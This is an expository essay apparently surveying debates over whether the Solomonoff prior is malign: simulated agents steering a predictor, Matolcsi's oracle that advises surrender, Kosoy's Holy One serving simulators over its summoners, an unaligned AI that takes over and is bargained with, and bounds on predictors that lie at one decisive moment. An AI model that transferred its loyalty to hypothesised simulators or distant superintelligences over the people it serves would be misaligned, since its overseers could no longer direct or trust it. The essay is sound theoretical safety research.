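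One reply was that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. Suppose a government consults ten experts. One of them can guess which signs of competence will impress the officials, and where the other nine are weak, without fully simulating any of them. The agents could similarly reason about which kinds of civilisation are common, how those civilisations would approximate the prior, and which decisions they would base on it. On this view, treating the agents as if they knew the prior exactly is an ordinary idealisation, like analysing an algorithm by its worst case.

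Nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out the thing that determines the result. For example, air behaves differently only in a thin layer next to an aircraft's wing, but a theory that ignores this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Here, each approximation of the prior contains programs whose inhabitants use a cruder approximation, which in turn contains programs whose inhabitants use an even cruder one. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small throughout the series.

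The defender offered chess programs as a counterexample. A program choosing a move has to account for how its opponent expects it to reply, and so on. It can't follow this chain to the end, but some programs play well even when they treat all later moves as random. He also pointed to reflective oracles, a construction that Christiano had worked on. A program can query such an oracle about the behaviour of programs that use the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some queries at random.

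A third participant doubted that the agents could send a message through such an oracle. If they always do the opposite of what it predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. If they always do what it predicts, many predictions are consistent, and nothing in the construction determines which one the oracle gives. The defender replied that even then a lot of information could get through. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, learning which two they are conveys 99 bits. The third participant asked for a mathematical model, but neither of them had one.

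Nostalgebraist's objection refutes one common version of the story, in which the agents simulate a world and watch someone use the exact prior, but it is less damaging to the idea that they could influence the prior. The agents don't have to compute M(x) to change it, because whatever they print changes it. They do have to predict the user's data, recognise an important question and guess how the user would react to the answer. If the user's world depends on the exact prior's predictions, no program can compute that world perfectly, which limits the direct program as well as the agents. The prior could also be computable. The defender suggested a prior over a finite list of programs that all stop, some of which would still contain worlds with clever agents.

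The remaining objection is that the argument lacks detail. One commenter thought it was better to criticise the scenario as confused than to call the argument wrong. He wrote that whether the prior is malign depends on how the user accesses it, what kind of approximation the user has, and how much other beings care about influencing the user's decisions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a later version in which a world called Predictoria relies on the prior and another called Adversaria simulates Predictoria. One reader remained unconvinced and predicted that the attack would fail at one of several points if anyone tried to formalise it.

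### Late starts and fast channels

*Malign Prior Arguments* lists X4vier's 2018 post "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign". One of X4vier's objections is that any rule the agents can control must start late, and specifying the starting time takes extra bits.

The direct program has to specify a starting time too. Picking out one second from the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits if every second is equally likely. The agents don't need any particular second, so they can prepare for the starting times with the shortest descriptions, such as step 10^100, and have their data ready when each one arrives. The output rule can also leave long gaps between bits without becoming much longer, which gives the agents as much time as they want to work out the next bit.

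*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers two physical versions of the objection. The first is that most of our universe is too far away for humans ever to affect, so most simple rules for reading it may read places we can't influence. The second is that some rules may read too fast. For example, agents in the Game of Life might have to set a cell to a chosen value at every tick, although simulating one moment of the Earth takes them many ticks. They could finish the simulation first and broadcast the results later, but their physics might not allow any machine to control a cell that quickly. Xu answers that the agents would then use the simplest channel they can control.

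X4vier accepted that an awkward output rule counts against the direct program too, but pointed out that Christiano's argument needs the agents to do better than the direct program, not just match it. Almost all of the direct program's length goes into finding the data, so the agents gain nothing if the output rule adds a similar length to their program. Christiano replied that it adds less, because the agents can choose the least awkward channel and make the anthropic update. X4vier eventually agreed. X4vier had also asked about agents such as AIXI, which choose actions as well as receiving data. In that case, a program also needs an input rule through which the user's actions enter the simulated world. Christiano had thought less about this case but expected the same reply to work.

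The timing objection therefore fails as a general argument. It would succeed in a world where every output rule the agents could control was longer than the rule that reads the camera. Nobody has worked out the rules for a specific world, so we don't know how common such worlds are.

### Would the influence be worth the computation?

The prior doesn't penalise running time, but long computations would use up the agents' own resources. X4vier argued that the search would take an enormous amount of computation. The agents would have to simulate many kinds of universe to find the ones they care about, and then perhaps their own universe to find plausible output rules. In return they would get a small influence over somebody else's beliefs, in competition with other civilisations. They might prefer to use the resources to simulate happy copies of themselves.

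Christiano thought the agents could manage the search, since they can do it once and send the results through every channel. Xu added that the search takes a roughly fixed amount of effort, while the number of worlds to influence may be very large. Both expected the agents to have the most trouble influencing users whose data depend on exact details of history. Christiano noted that even this dependence might not protect an AI that only reasons about the prior, because the AI can't check the historical details any better than the agents can.

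The objection also has to apply to nearly every civilisation. If the search takes too many resources for 90 per cent of them, the agents' combined weight falls by a factor of ten, or a little over three bits. Christiano pointed out that a few very large universes would be enough, as long as some of their inhabitants care about what happens in small universes.

Christiano had proposed that the agents could save resources by deciding at random whether to take part. Cohen doubted this. Someone who thinks a pair of shoes isn't worth $100 can reduce the expected price to $1 by buying it with a probability of 1 per cent, but the expected benefit falls by the same factor. Christiano answered that influence doesn't fall in proportion to weight, as in the earlier example of a group with a large lead. This reply works only for agents who already have such a lead.

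Christiano also argued that competition can't make the prior safe. If few civilisations were manipulating the prior, each would gain a lot of influence, so more would join. They would stop joining only when manipulators held most of the weight.

This assumes that control is worth more than the resources needed to compete for it. Suppose that control of a decision is worth 100 units of resources, an attempt uses one unit, and each manipulator has the same weight as the direct program. If influence is proportional to weight, civilisations will keep joining until there are 99 of them, holding 99 per cent of the weight. If an attempt uses 200 units, none will join and the forecast will not be manipulated. The objection that the search takes too many resources can therefore succeed, but only if it takes more than the influence is worth to practically everyone who could carry it out. No one has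 estimated what the search would take or what the influence would be worth.

### Do rival civilisations cancel out?

Different civilisations want different things, so for any decision, one might expect as many to push one way as the other. They would realise this and save their resources.

Xu doubts that the forces would be equal. Weight falls so quickly with program length that the simplest world may outweigh all the others combined. Civilisations with different values would also care about different decisions, so there might be only one serious competitor for each. If 100 equally powerful civilisations wanted to control the same decision, each could agree to act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that on average one would be in control. They might also all push for an agreed compromise. They can't communicate, so each would have to predict what the others would accept, which is known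 as acausal trade. Christiano expects such agreements to work but describes this as a minority view.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argues that if simulations of Predictoria greatly outweigh the real one, its inhabitants should constantly expect departures from their normal physics, perhaps in many directions. They would then have a strong reason to study what the various simulators want instead of assuming their aims cancel out.

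Even perfect cancellation would not restore an accurate forecast. Suppose simulated agents hold 99 per cent of the weight, with half of it on predictions that a new machine will work and half on predictions that it will fail. The direct program, with the remaining 1 per cent, correctly predicts failure. The prior then gives failure a probability of 50.5 per cent. No civilisation has gained an advantage, but the user has lost a forecast that would have been nearly certain. Cancellation helps the user only if the agents foresee it and decide not to interfere.

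### Counting worlds and targets

In a review published under Xu's essay, the reviewer objects that nobody in these exchanges counts anything. The reviewer would like someone to at least try to estimate how many worlds full of agents have programs shorter than some length m, and how many people who base decisions on the Solomonoff prior live in worlds with programs shorter than some length n. The reviewer suspects that verbal arguments make it easy to lose track of which number is larger.

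Agents who target more users have less weight for each. Suppose that the agents' programs together hold 2^-30 of the prior and divide it equally among all the important users, and that each user's direct program has a weight of 2^-100. If there are 2^50 users, each gets 2^-80 from the agents, which outweighs the direct program by a factor of about a million. If there are 2^80 users, each gets 2^-110, and the direct program outweighs the agents' share by a factor of about 1,000. The agents can outweigh the direct program for every user they target only if their combined weight exceeds the combined weight of those direct programs.

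The two groups may also overlap. The reviewer notes that anyone who uses the prior must live in a world that allows enormous computations, and that such worlds are also good places for simulated agents. The same programs might then produce both the manipulators and their targets. If so, the bits needed to specify the laws of physics cancel out, and the comparison depends only on how many bits it takes to read a deliberate signal versus a user's data.

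Simulated agents may find few users to influence, because people who know about the danger may avoid even a close approximation of the prior. Xu suggests that if humans refuse to rely on the prior for this reason, civilisations elsewhere probably do the same, leaving nobody to influence. But a single careless group could still give the agents someone to influence. In a world with extremely powerful computers, people might start basing decisions on a close approximation as soon as one of them thought of the idea, before anyone had considered who might be trying to influence it.

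## Is belief in the simulators a mistake or a correct inference?

If simulated agents hold most of the weight for some user's data, the Solomonoff prior predicts that the user's world will soon depart from its usual physics in whatever way suits the agents. Some writers see this as an error and look for the faulty assumption behind it. Others think that any good reasoner who expected so many simulations would also expect interference. If they are right, replacing the prior with a better method of reasoning won't remove the problem.

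### An oracle that suspects a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells the story without Solomonoff induction. In it, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions with its honest best prediction. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

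The humans would win the war by ordinary calculations, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle also takes into account the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may greatly outnumber real ones. A short simulation containing only the oracle and its observations would take little computation, so there could be millions of simulated crises for every real one. Someone might run these simulations to control the answers of oracles in real worlds, by making them conclude that they are probably simulated.

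The oracle then estimates what such simulators want. It finds that more civilisations share the aliens' values than human values, so it expects the simulators to show it a disapproving President after a war and an approving one after a surrender. Given these beliefs, it honestly predicts that surrender is more likely to win approval.

In Matolcsi's argument, the simulators live in a large universe and run many simulations. In Christiano's, they live in a universe with a short description, and they may need only one simulation if it runs in a place that is easy to describe. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same, and that questions about tiny Turing machines and uncomputability have mostly been a distraction.

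A commenter objected that the oracle can't learn what the simulators want, because civilisations with almost any values might run simulations. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligent AI could learn at least a little about their values, and that this is enough. How much the oracle must learn depends on how sure it is that it is simulated. Suppose that in the real world the President is certain to approve of war and disapprove of surrender, while 51 per cent of simulators reward surrender and 49 per cent reward war. If the oracle is 99 per cent sure that it is simulated, surrender has a 50.5 per cent chance of approval and war has 49.5 per cent. If it is only 90 per cent sure, war has 54 per cent and surrender 46 per cent.

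Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, at first rejected all of this. In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, he wrote that such considerations don't apply to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction, and that informal arguments make it easy to miscalculate program lengths. He also had a more basic reason for doubting that the prior is malign, which he describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. He thought the prior represented sound reasoning, so if it gave real weight to simulators who might interfere, people should take the possibility equally seriously, and it made no sense to call this an attack.

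### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wei Dai responded to an earlier rebuttal by Wyeth by explicitly comparing program lengths. Dai assumes that Predictoria, which uses the prior, and Adversaria, which simulates it, share the same laws of physics and differ only in their initial states. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its universe and built a trillion full-scale physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events.

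The shortest program for the real Predictoria has a length of

K(physics) + K(Predictoria's initial state, given the physics) + K(pointer to the planet)

and the shortest program for one of the copies has a length of

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's initial state, given the physics) + K(pointer to the copy)

The physics is the same in both. The initial states should take about the same number of bits to specify, and each pointer picks out one place in a universe. A copy therefore has roughly the same weight as the original, and a trillion copies together have roughly a trillion times that weight. The nanobots and the technology for building the copies don't make the program longer, because they develop from Adversaria's initial state.

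Dai acknowledges that only some civilisations will choose to do this. But if one in a million does, the copies still outweigh the original by a factor of a million. Dai also doesn't expect the copies to lose weight as Predictoria keeps observing normal physics. After the nanobots act, a copy no longer matches the real Predictoria's data, but its builders can stop it and use the same resources to start a new copy from the point an untouched Predictoria has reached. Wyeth thinks the copies must lose weight eventually, because the moments worth altering become rarer.

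Wyeth also denies that running a trillion simulations gives Adversaria a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. All the pointers into a universe share that universe's weight. If one copy's location takes only 20 bits to specify, that copy already has about a millionth of Adversaria's weight, so adding more copies can multiply their combined weight by at most a million. Dai's trillionfold advantage holds only if every copy and the real planet need pointers of about the same length.

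If Dai's assumptions are true, though, belief in the simulators looks like a correct inference. Anyone who accepted that there were a trillion indistinguishable copies of Predictoria and one original would have reason to think they lived in a copy, whether or not they had heard of the Solomonoff prior.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay described the choice as a trade. If the prior gives each universe the right weight, Adversaria is offering a reasonable deal: Predictoria does what Adversaria wants in return for good treatment in the copies. But if the prior gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler, Adversaria can persuade Predictoria to give up its whole universe for a small share of Adversaria's. The commenter thought that any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude could be exploited in the same way.

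Wyeth answered that experience should correct an agent's mistaken belief about which universe it is in. When the simulators' promised reward doesn't arrive, the hypothesis that they exist loses weight. He conceded that threats could remain credible for longer, because an agent that obeys a threat never finds out whether it was empty, as with the hell in the dogmatic prior. The commenter replied that the agent might discover a broken promise too late, after doing something irreversible such as handing over all its power.

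### The surprise of being an observer

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks she can identify the assumption that causes the trouble. Her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tells the story of wizards who summon a being to save their world. They call it the Holy One, and their spell has given it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it.

The Holy One comes to believe in the simulators by studying which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want, a subject it calls metacosmology. It decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to fulfil their desires instead of the wizards'. In an alternative ending, it uses the simulators' desires to predict how they will change the laws of its world.

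Kosoy draws three conditions from the story. The reasoner must prefer simple explanations. Its hypotheses must refer directly to its own observations and actions, an approach she calls cartesian after René Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the physical world. The reasoner must also be intelligent enough to work out metacosmology.

None of these conditions involves Solomonoff induction, and Kosoy disagrees with Xu's suggestion that the prior's strangeness is to blame. She thinks every powerful agent needs a preference for simple explanations, and that relying on an AI being too unintelligent to do metacosmology would be dangerous. She therefore concludes that a robust defence probably has to eliminate cartesian hypotheses, because these need a bridge rule and simulators can supply a shorter one.

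The conclusion also depends on who is reasoning. A milkmaid in the Holy One's world has less reason to think she is simulated, because simulators who want to influence important decisions would have little interest in her. Similarly, in Matolcsi's story, when the oracle's advice gives a farmer's planet to the aliens, the farmer asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard him speak. So even if the oracle has reasoned correctly about its own observations, people with different evidence about their own existence have no reason to adopt its conclusion. Wyeth's earlier view, that people should share whatever fears the prior supports, doesn't account for this difference in evidence.

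### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, who explained the argument slightly differently. His 2025 essay argues that Solomonoff induction errs by leaving out something people know, which is that anything making inferences about the universe is itself part of the universe. The Solomonoff prior allows for observations that come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so a program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors or a living brain.

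Adversaria's simulators, by contrast, are interested only in decision makers. Wyeth originally objected that a program for Adversaria must also specify which planet it simulates. He now accepts that most of this information adds no length to the program, because the simulators ignore planets without life.

The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| What the program has to specify | Plain world (bits) | World with simulators (bits) |
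|---|---|---|
| Laws and initial state | 400 | 400 |
| A thinking being, or a channel that simulators control | 200 | 30 |
| Which thinking being | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 650 | 480 |

Here the simulators lead by 170 bits. Suppose instead that the predictor assumes its data reach some thinking being. The plain world no longer needs the 200 bits that distinguish thinking beings from stars and dust, so its total falls to 450. In the other world, the program must now pick out a simulated user from all the thinking beings there. If one in 1,000 is a simulated user, this takes 10 bits and brings the total to 460, which puts the plain world ahead by 10 bits.

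Correcting the error therefore removes an enormous advantage, but it doesn't show that simulations are improbable. If Adversaria devoted most of its resources to copies of one user, as in Dai's example, its program would need fewer bits to choose among thinking beings, and the simulation hypothesis could again be the more probable one.

Wyeth still has many doubts about Adversaria. Its universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there, because a program that specified the intelligence directly would be longer than one that pointed to the real Predictoria. The researcher Abram Demski noticed that life may also have to evolve quickly, since specifying a very late time could take many bits. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other mathematically possible universes. Wyeth suspects this desire is a philosophical mistake. If several such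 civilisations exist, they may have to coordinate, although none can compute the prior they are trying to influence.

The argument also requires Predictoria's world to be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, which will be difficult if it is limited to computable methods. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't think Adversaria has a drastic advantage. He concludes that the argument contains no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

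Wyeth compares the argument with one that might persuade a follower of Descartes to believe in God. In that argument, it would be surprising to find yourself a conscious being and not a rock, unless a conscious creator had taken a personal interest in you, so you should work out what the creator wants and do it, in case he overturns the natural order to punish you. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists". He used to believe that such an argument would fail under Solomonoff induction because God is too complex. He now thinks Solomonoff induction gives the argument more weight than people should, because it makes the existence of a thinking observer surprising.

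The comparison doesn't apply to every reason for believing in a creator. Suppose metacosmology could explain the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, as the value that simulators like best, and no other explanation existed. Kosoy suggests that it would then be rational for an AI to reason about the simulators, because its evidence would be about the laws of its world and not just its own importance.

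Another commenter asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she spent enough time on metacosmology. He argued that if she would, she seemed to be on the simulators' side, and if she wouldn't, an equally capable AI shouldn't believe it either. Kosoy replied that the story seems unconvincing only because nobody yet knows much metacosmology. The commenter had also said that no such argument would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy answered that surgeons cut people open with scalpels to help them, and that people sometimes do counterintuitive things because they believe gods would send them to heaven or hell.

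Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to make the wider problem precise in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They try to prove the commonly alleged failures of AIXI as a model of an agent that is part of its environment. They focus on a variant that uses the universal prior to predict the agent's own actions as well as its perceptions.

### A belief that the simulators can make true

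Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a version that could affect even an AI that knows it is part of the world. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of the AI, and the AI can't tell itself apart from them. The most probable cause of the AI's observations is then a simulation that the superintelligence controls.

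This is especially dangerous if the AI's goals refer to the causes of what it observes. Suppose an AI receives typed instructions and tries to do what the programmers who typed them really want. If the AI concludes that the keystrokes probably come from a simulation, the superintelligence can change whose wishes the AI tries to satisfy.

According to the article, the attack should work by default under three conditions. The AI must use naturalised induction, which treats the reasoner as part of the world, or something similar. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in our part of the universe, and to consider the AI's predictions of their actions when choosing what to do. Its goals must also be open to manipulation through its beliefs about its environment.

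The condition about naturalised induction limits what Kosoy's and Wyeth's diagnosis can achieve. An AI that isn't surprised to be running on a computer can still believe that most computers running programs like it belong to someone else. Kosoy concedes that her proposal to remove bridge rules would leave some malign hypotheses, though without their astronomical advantage.

Yudkowsky points out that the direct harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would prefer to have the AI expect simulations without having to run them. A commenter on the Arbital article replied that this bluff would fail against an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence. But simulating an AI early in its development takes very little computation, so the superintelligence would run the simulations. The AI's belief that it is probably simulated would then be well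 founded, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

One participant in the same discussion thought that an AI which gives equal probability to being each of its copies has failed to learn, whether or not the simulations exist. If the AI has expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation and has been wrong each time, it should learn the general rule that it isn't in one. The participant thought that calling the original belief true or false presupposed too much philosophy.

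This can't settle the question for Dai's copies. If a simulator imitates the real world perfectly until one chosen moment, and the AI already knows which moment to expect, the AI has no failed predictions to learn from. Before that moment, the AI's record would be the same in a copy as in the original, and the two sides would be disagreeing about how to divide probability between identical histories.

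Arbital recommends that most AIs not think about distant superintelligences at all. A reader thought this was futile because an advanced AI would think of any scenario people can imagine. The reader was more optimistic that straightforward methods could prevent the problem.

### Acting as if outside the simulation

Even if belief in the simulators is correct, it needn't determine a decision. Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was asking the oracle how likely the President was to approve. Events in the real world matter more than events in a short simulation, so the humans should have weighted each possibility by how much their decision would matter in it.

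Suppose the oracle is right that it has only a one in 1,000 chance of being in the real world. Fighting there would save whole planets, which is worth a million units of value, while surrendering in a simulation would be worth one unit. The expected value of fighting is 1,000, and that of surrendering is slightly less than one. Matolcsi applies this reasoning to his own life. He thinks he may well be in a simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing it, because money would be worth almost nothing if he won.

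The reply depends on what the simulators can offer. If they promise rewards in their own vast universe, the simulated decision may matter more than the real one. Matolcsi thinks an agent should accept such an offer when the deal is fair, and he doesn't regard the offer as manipulation. He thinks the oracle's error was to give up everything for a single favourable observation. His view answers the objection that the agent has been tricked only if the agent can judge how likely the simulators are to keep their promise.

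In a forum discussion of Christiano's argument, one participant imagined an alien superintelligence, Mu, with strong incentives to simulate an AI. He argued that any rational agent, including a human, should then act as if it is probably inside Mu's simulation. This problem would therefore affect most realistic AI designs, since every capable AI has to reason about things it can't simulate exactly.

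He considered the reply that the AI should act as if it is outside the simulation. Updateless decision theory, which chooses the best policy for all of an agent's copies together, would recommend this if the copies outside have much more influence on the universe. But the AI would need to know its goals to judge which outcomes matter most. Suppose it is still learning them by watching people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Mu could convince it that the beings it watches are "mumans", who look like humans but want whatever Mu wants.

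A reader later objected that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates, so a real AI that ignores simulation hypotheses while it learns will observe real humans and learn the right goals. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses the AI should ignore, and the reader agreed that he had overlooked this difficulty. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy calls a prior designed to exclude simulation hypotheses an "atheist prior", and she also thinks it might be very difficult to construct. She adds that people who studied metacosmology would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

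The distinction between probability and importance therefore protects an agent with fixed goals better than one that is still learning what to value. It does not protect a system that only reports probabilities, because such a system reports the same numbers however important the decision is.

### Using the argument to restrain an AI

People could also use simulations to influence an AI. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that a friendly AI might manipulate an unfriendly one this way, and Bostrom later discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns it into a detailed proposal.

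Suppose humanity builds an AI that shares its values and eventually controls a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that our descendants should then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations but commits to leaving humans free on Earth, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or tests whether it is simulated before making the commitment, would get at most a server to run on.

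An AI that has taken over the real world would face the same choice without knowing that its world is real. Suppose it wants as many paper clips as possible and values every planet equally. Sparing Earth loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a simulation of this kind. Sparing Earth is therefore the better choice if the probability of such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The AI could spare Earth without any error in its reasoning, even though it isn't in a simulation.

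The AI researcher Nate Soares doubts that the offer would convince the AI. He accepts that some copies of any agent are in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this period of history. He hopes that an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that some people would keep the bargain.

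Soares also questions whether the successful civilisations would have enough resources to do this. If a world like ours needs 75 lucky coin flips to avoid an AI takeover, only one in about 4 × 10^22 such worlds will succeed. Even using all their resources, the survivors would struggle to secure one star for the worlds that failed. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He adds that the relevant odds are those for worlds that resembled ours 200 years ago, because the outcome was less settled then.

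## Do the accuracy guarantees protect against a single decisive error?

Even if the prior gives simulated agents far too much weight, the mistake might do no lasting harm. The log-loss bound guarantees that Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. Agents who distort a user's forecasts predict worse than a program that models the data directly, so they should lose weight as data come in. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this objection in a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

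### Enough data should remove the agents

Xu argued that the agents can't predict well in every world, but only need to do so in the worlds they care about. Wentworth replies that specialising doesn't help them because, with enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff induction in any computable world. He says the agents use up their influence by exercising it. He concludes that the problem must go away if people give the predictor enough data before asking it for anything, but nobody can know how much is enough, because the amount depends on a constant that no algorithm can compute.

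The argument works well against steady manipulation. Suppose the agents lead the direct program by 20 bits and want to shift a daily forecast from its correct value of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. On average, each distorted forecast adds about 0.03 bits to their log loss, so they lose their lead after about 680 days.

Wentworth makes an exception for worlds whose behaviour depends on the predictor's output. He thinks the guarantee fails there because Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so a world that responds to it isn't computable either. His examples include AIXI, whose future data depend on its own actions, and the story of Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In another example, the world contains a copy of the predictor and uses it to make every guess wrong.

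In the third example, the world always produces the bit that the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor's best guess is wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The log-loss bound still holds, because it assumes nothing about the data. A program that always gives each bit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per step, and Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that program's by at most a fixed number of bits. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that this kind of bound holds against computable predictors even when the environment is uncomputable. However, there may be no program that predicts such a world accurately, and therefore no honest program to overtake the agents.

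Wentworth concludes that the prior is malign only in particular environments. Researchers already knew that Solomonoff induction deals badly with worlds that contain the predictor or respond to it. He expects that once they can handle such worlds better, the problem of hostile agents will disappear without a separate fix.

### A lie that costs 20 bits

Agents can do serious damage without pushing the predictor's errors past the bound, even when its predictions don't affect the world. Suppose the direct program is 1,000 bits long and always right, while a hostile program is 980 bits long and prints the same data until one important decision, when it prints a false outcome.

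No data from before the decision can distinguish the two programs, so the hostile program keeps 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the direct program, however many observations the user has made. At the decision, the prior therefore gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million. Observing that outcome rules out the hostile program, and the direct program's later predictions are all correct.

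The false prediction adds 20 bits to the total loss, and the bound allows 1,000. Averaged over a million predictions, those 20 bits come to 0.00002 bits each. The total stays within the bound even if the predictor made many errors while it was learning. Just before the decision, the two programs have a combined weight of slightly more than 2^-980, so the loss up to that point is less than 980 bits. The shorter program therefore lowers the limit on the earlier loss by 20 bits, the same amount that the false prediction adds.

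If the truth is deterministic, the bound allows up to K errors, or fewer if the wrong predictions are more confident. The limits for a direct program of 1,000 bits are as follows.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Loss per error (bits) | Errors the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 100 |
| About one in a million | 20 | 50 |
| 2^-1000 | 1,000 | 1 |

In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain that for binary data we can't expect a better general limit than K errors, because the predictor can learn only one bit about its environment from each observation.

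Several hostile programs could also mislead the user in turn. Suppose that 20 of them have lengths of 980, 981 and so on up to 999 bits, and that each makes a false prediction at a different decision, the shortest program first. At each decision, that program has more than half of the remaining weight, so the prior favours the false outcome all 20 times. The total loss is only about 21 bits.

If the outcomes are partly random, a deliberately false prediction doesn't necessarily rule out the program that makes it. Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and agents with a 20-bit lead put the chance at 1 per cent. If the machine fails, their lead falls by about 5.6 bits, but they still have more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. If it works, their lead grows by almost a bit.

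Log loss doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Rathmanner and Hutter give a separate bound for the losses that result from decisions, with each loss scaled to between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the true process would lose nothing, the predictor's total expected loss is at most 2K × ln 2, or about 1,386 when K is 1,000. But the worst possible result of a decision counts as a loss of only 1, so a limit of 1,386 offers no protection against it, even if that result is the death of everyone who relies on the predictor.

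### Outcomes that come too late or never

Christiano replied to Wentworth that some important decisions bring no feedback. Agents who can recognise these decisions can predict honestly everywhere else and lie only there. He agreed that a malign prior wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

In the 20-bit example, the user learns the truth and the hostile program loses its weight. But if the machine kills the user and destroys the camera, no further data arrive to rule the program out. The bound still holds for all the data the user received.

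Other outcomes are never observed because the user's choice prevents them. Suppose the user asks about two machines, and the agents correctly predict that the second will work but falsely predict that the first will explode. The user builds the second machine, which works, and never tests the first. The lie adds nothing to the agents' log loss, so the bound doesn't limit how often they can repeat the trick in later decisions. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* raised this possibility and pointed out that agents with goals can wait as long as they like before lying. The commenter thought error bounds were useless against such agents and would "maybe pay $400" for a post explaining how the bounds could rule them out.

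Wentworth liked describing the problem in terms of feedback, but he didn't think catastrophes were central to it. He thought it mattered more whether people can tell which answer is right. If they can do this for every kind of question that an agent might recognise, they can prepare suitable training data and remove the agents before relying on the predictor. Christiano answered that people also have to find the relevant questions in advance. If they miss one kind, they may die the first time it comes up, even if they could have judged the answer correctly. For example, training a predictor on the records of 10,000 old machines wouldn't affect agents who are waiting to lie about a new one.

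Christiano also doubted that a better treatment of reflection, such as replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, would solve the problem. He thought a creature in a computable universe could be vulnerable too, if it used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior.

People act on important forecasts, so Wentworth's exception covers most of the cases that matter. But the agents don't need it. They could tell the user that an asteroid will miss the Earth when it will hit. Handling reflection better wouldn't correct this lie, because the forecast doesn't affect the asteroid's path. The lie could still keep the user from preparing for the impact.

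Feedback can also contain too little information. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter notes that each error in sequence prediction at least halves the weight given to the observed data. An acting agent's error might eliminate only one program, so he could prove only a limit of about 2^K errors, although he suspected that a better one existed. Chernov and colleagues later described a case that needs this many errors. An agent that has to guess a 20-bit code and learns only whether each guess is right may make more than a million wrong guesses, while a predictor that sees the code makes at most about 20 errors.

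### What past data guarantee about the next prediction

For simpler sets of hypotheses, a long record gives some assurance about the next prediction. After 10,000 tosses of a biased coin, for example, we can typically estimate its chance of heads to within about one percentage point. But the Solomonoff prior also includes programs that match the record so far and behave differently from the next step onwards. Hutter acknowledges that the bounds on total error give no guarantee about the next prediction after a fixed number of observations.

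There is, however, a bound on the loss still to come. If the truth is deterministic and the user has made n observations, Chernov and colleagues prove that the future log loss is at most

K(true process, given the observations) + K(n)

plus a constant. The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the true process for someone who already has the observations.

The proof uses a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the whole mixture for the first n observations, then switches to a law specified using those observations. Until the switch, it predicts exactly as well as the mixture, however much of the mixture's weight belongs to hostile programs. Its only penalty is for the information needed to specify when to switch and which law to use.

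This limits how much weight the agents can have. In the earlier bit budget, they led the direct program by 162 bits. After about a million observations, K(n) is at most around 30 bits. If specifying the true process given the observations took fewer than about 130 more bits, the agents couldn't have a 162-bit lead (ignoring the constant). But K(n) is about 20 bits or more for most numbers near a million. So even if the observations determined the true process completely, the bound would still allow one false prediction with odds of a million to one.

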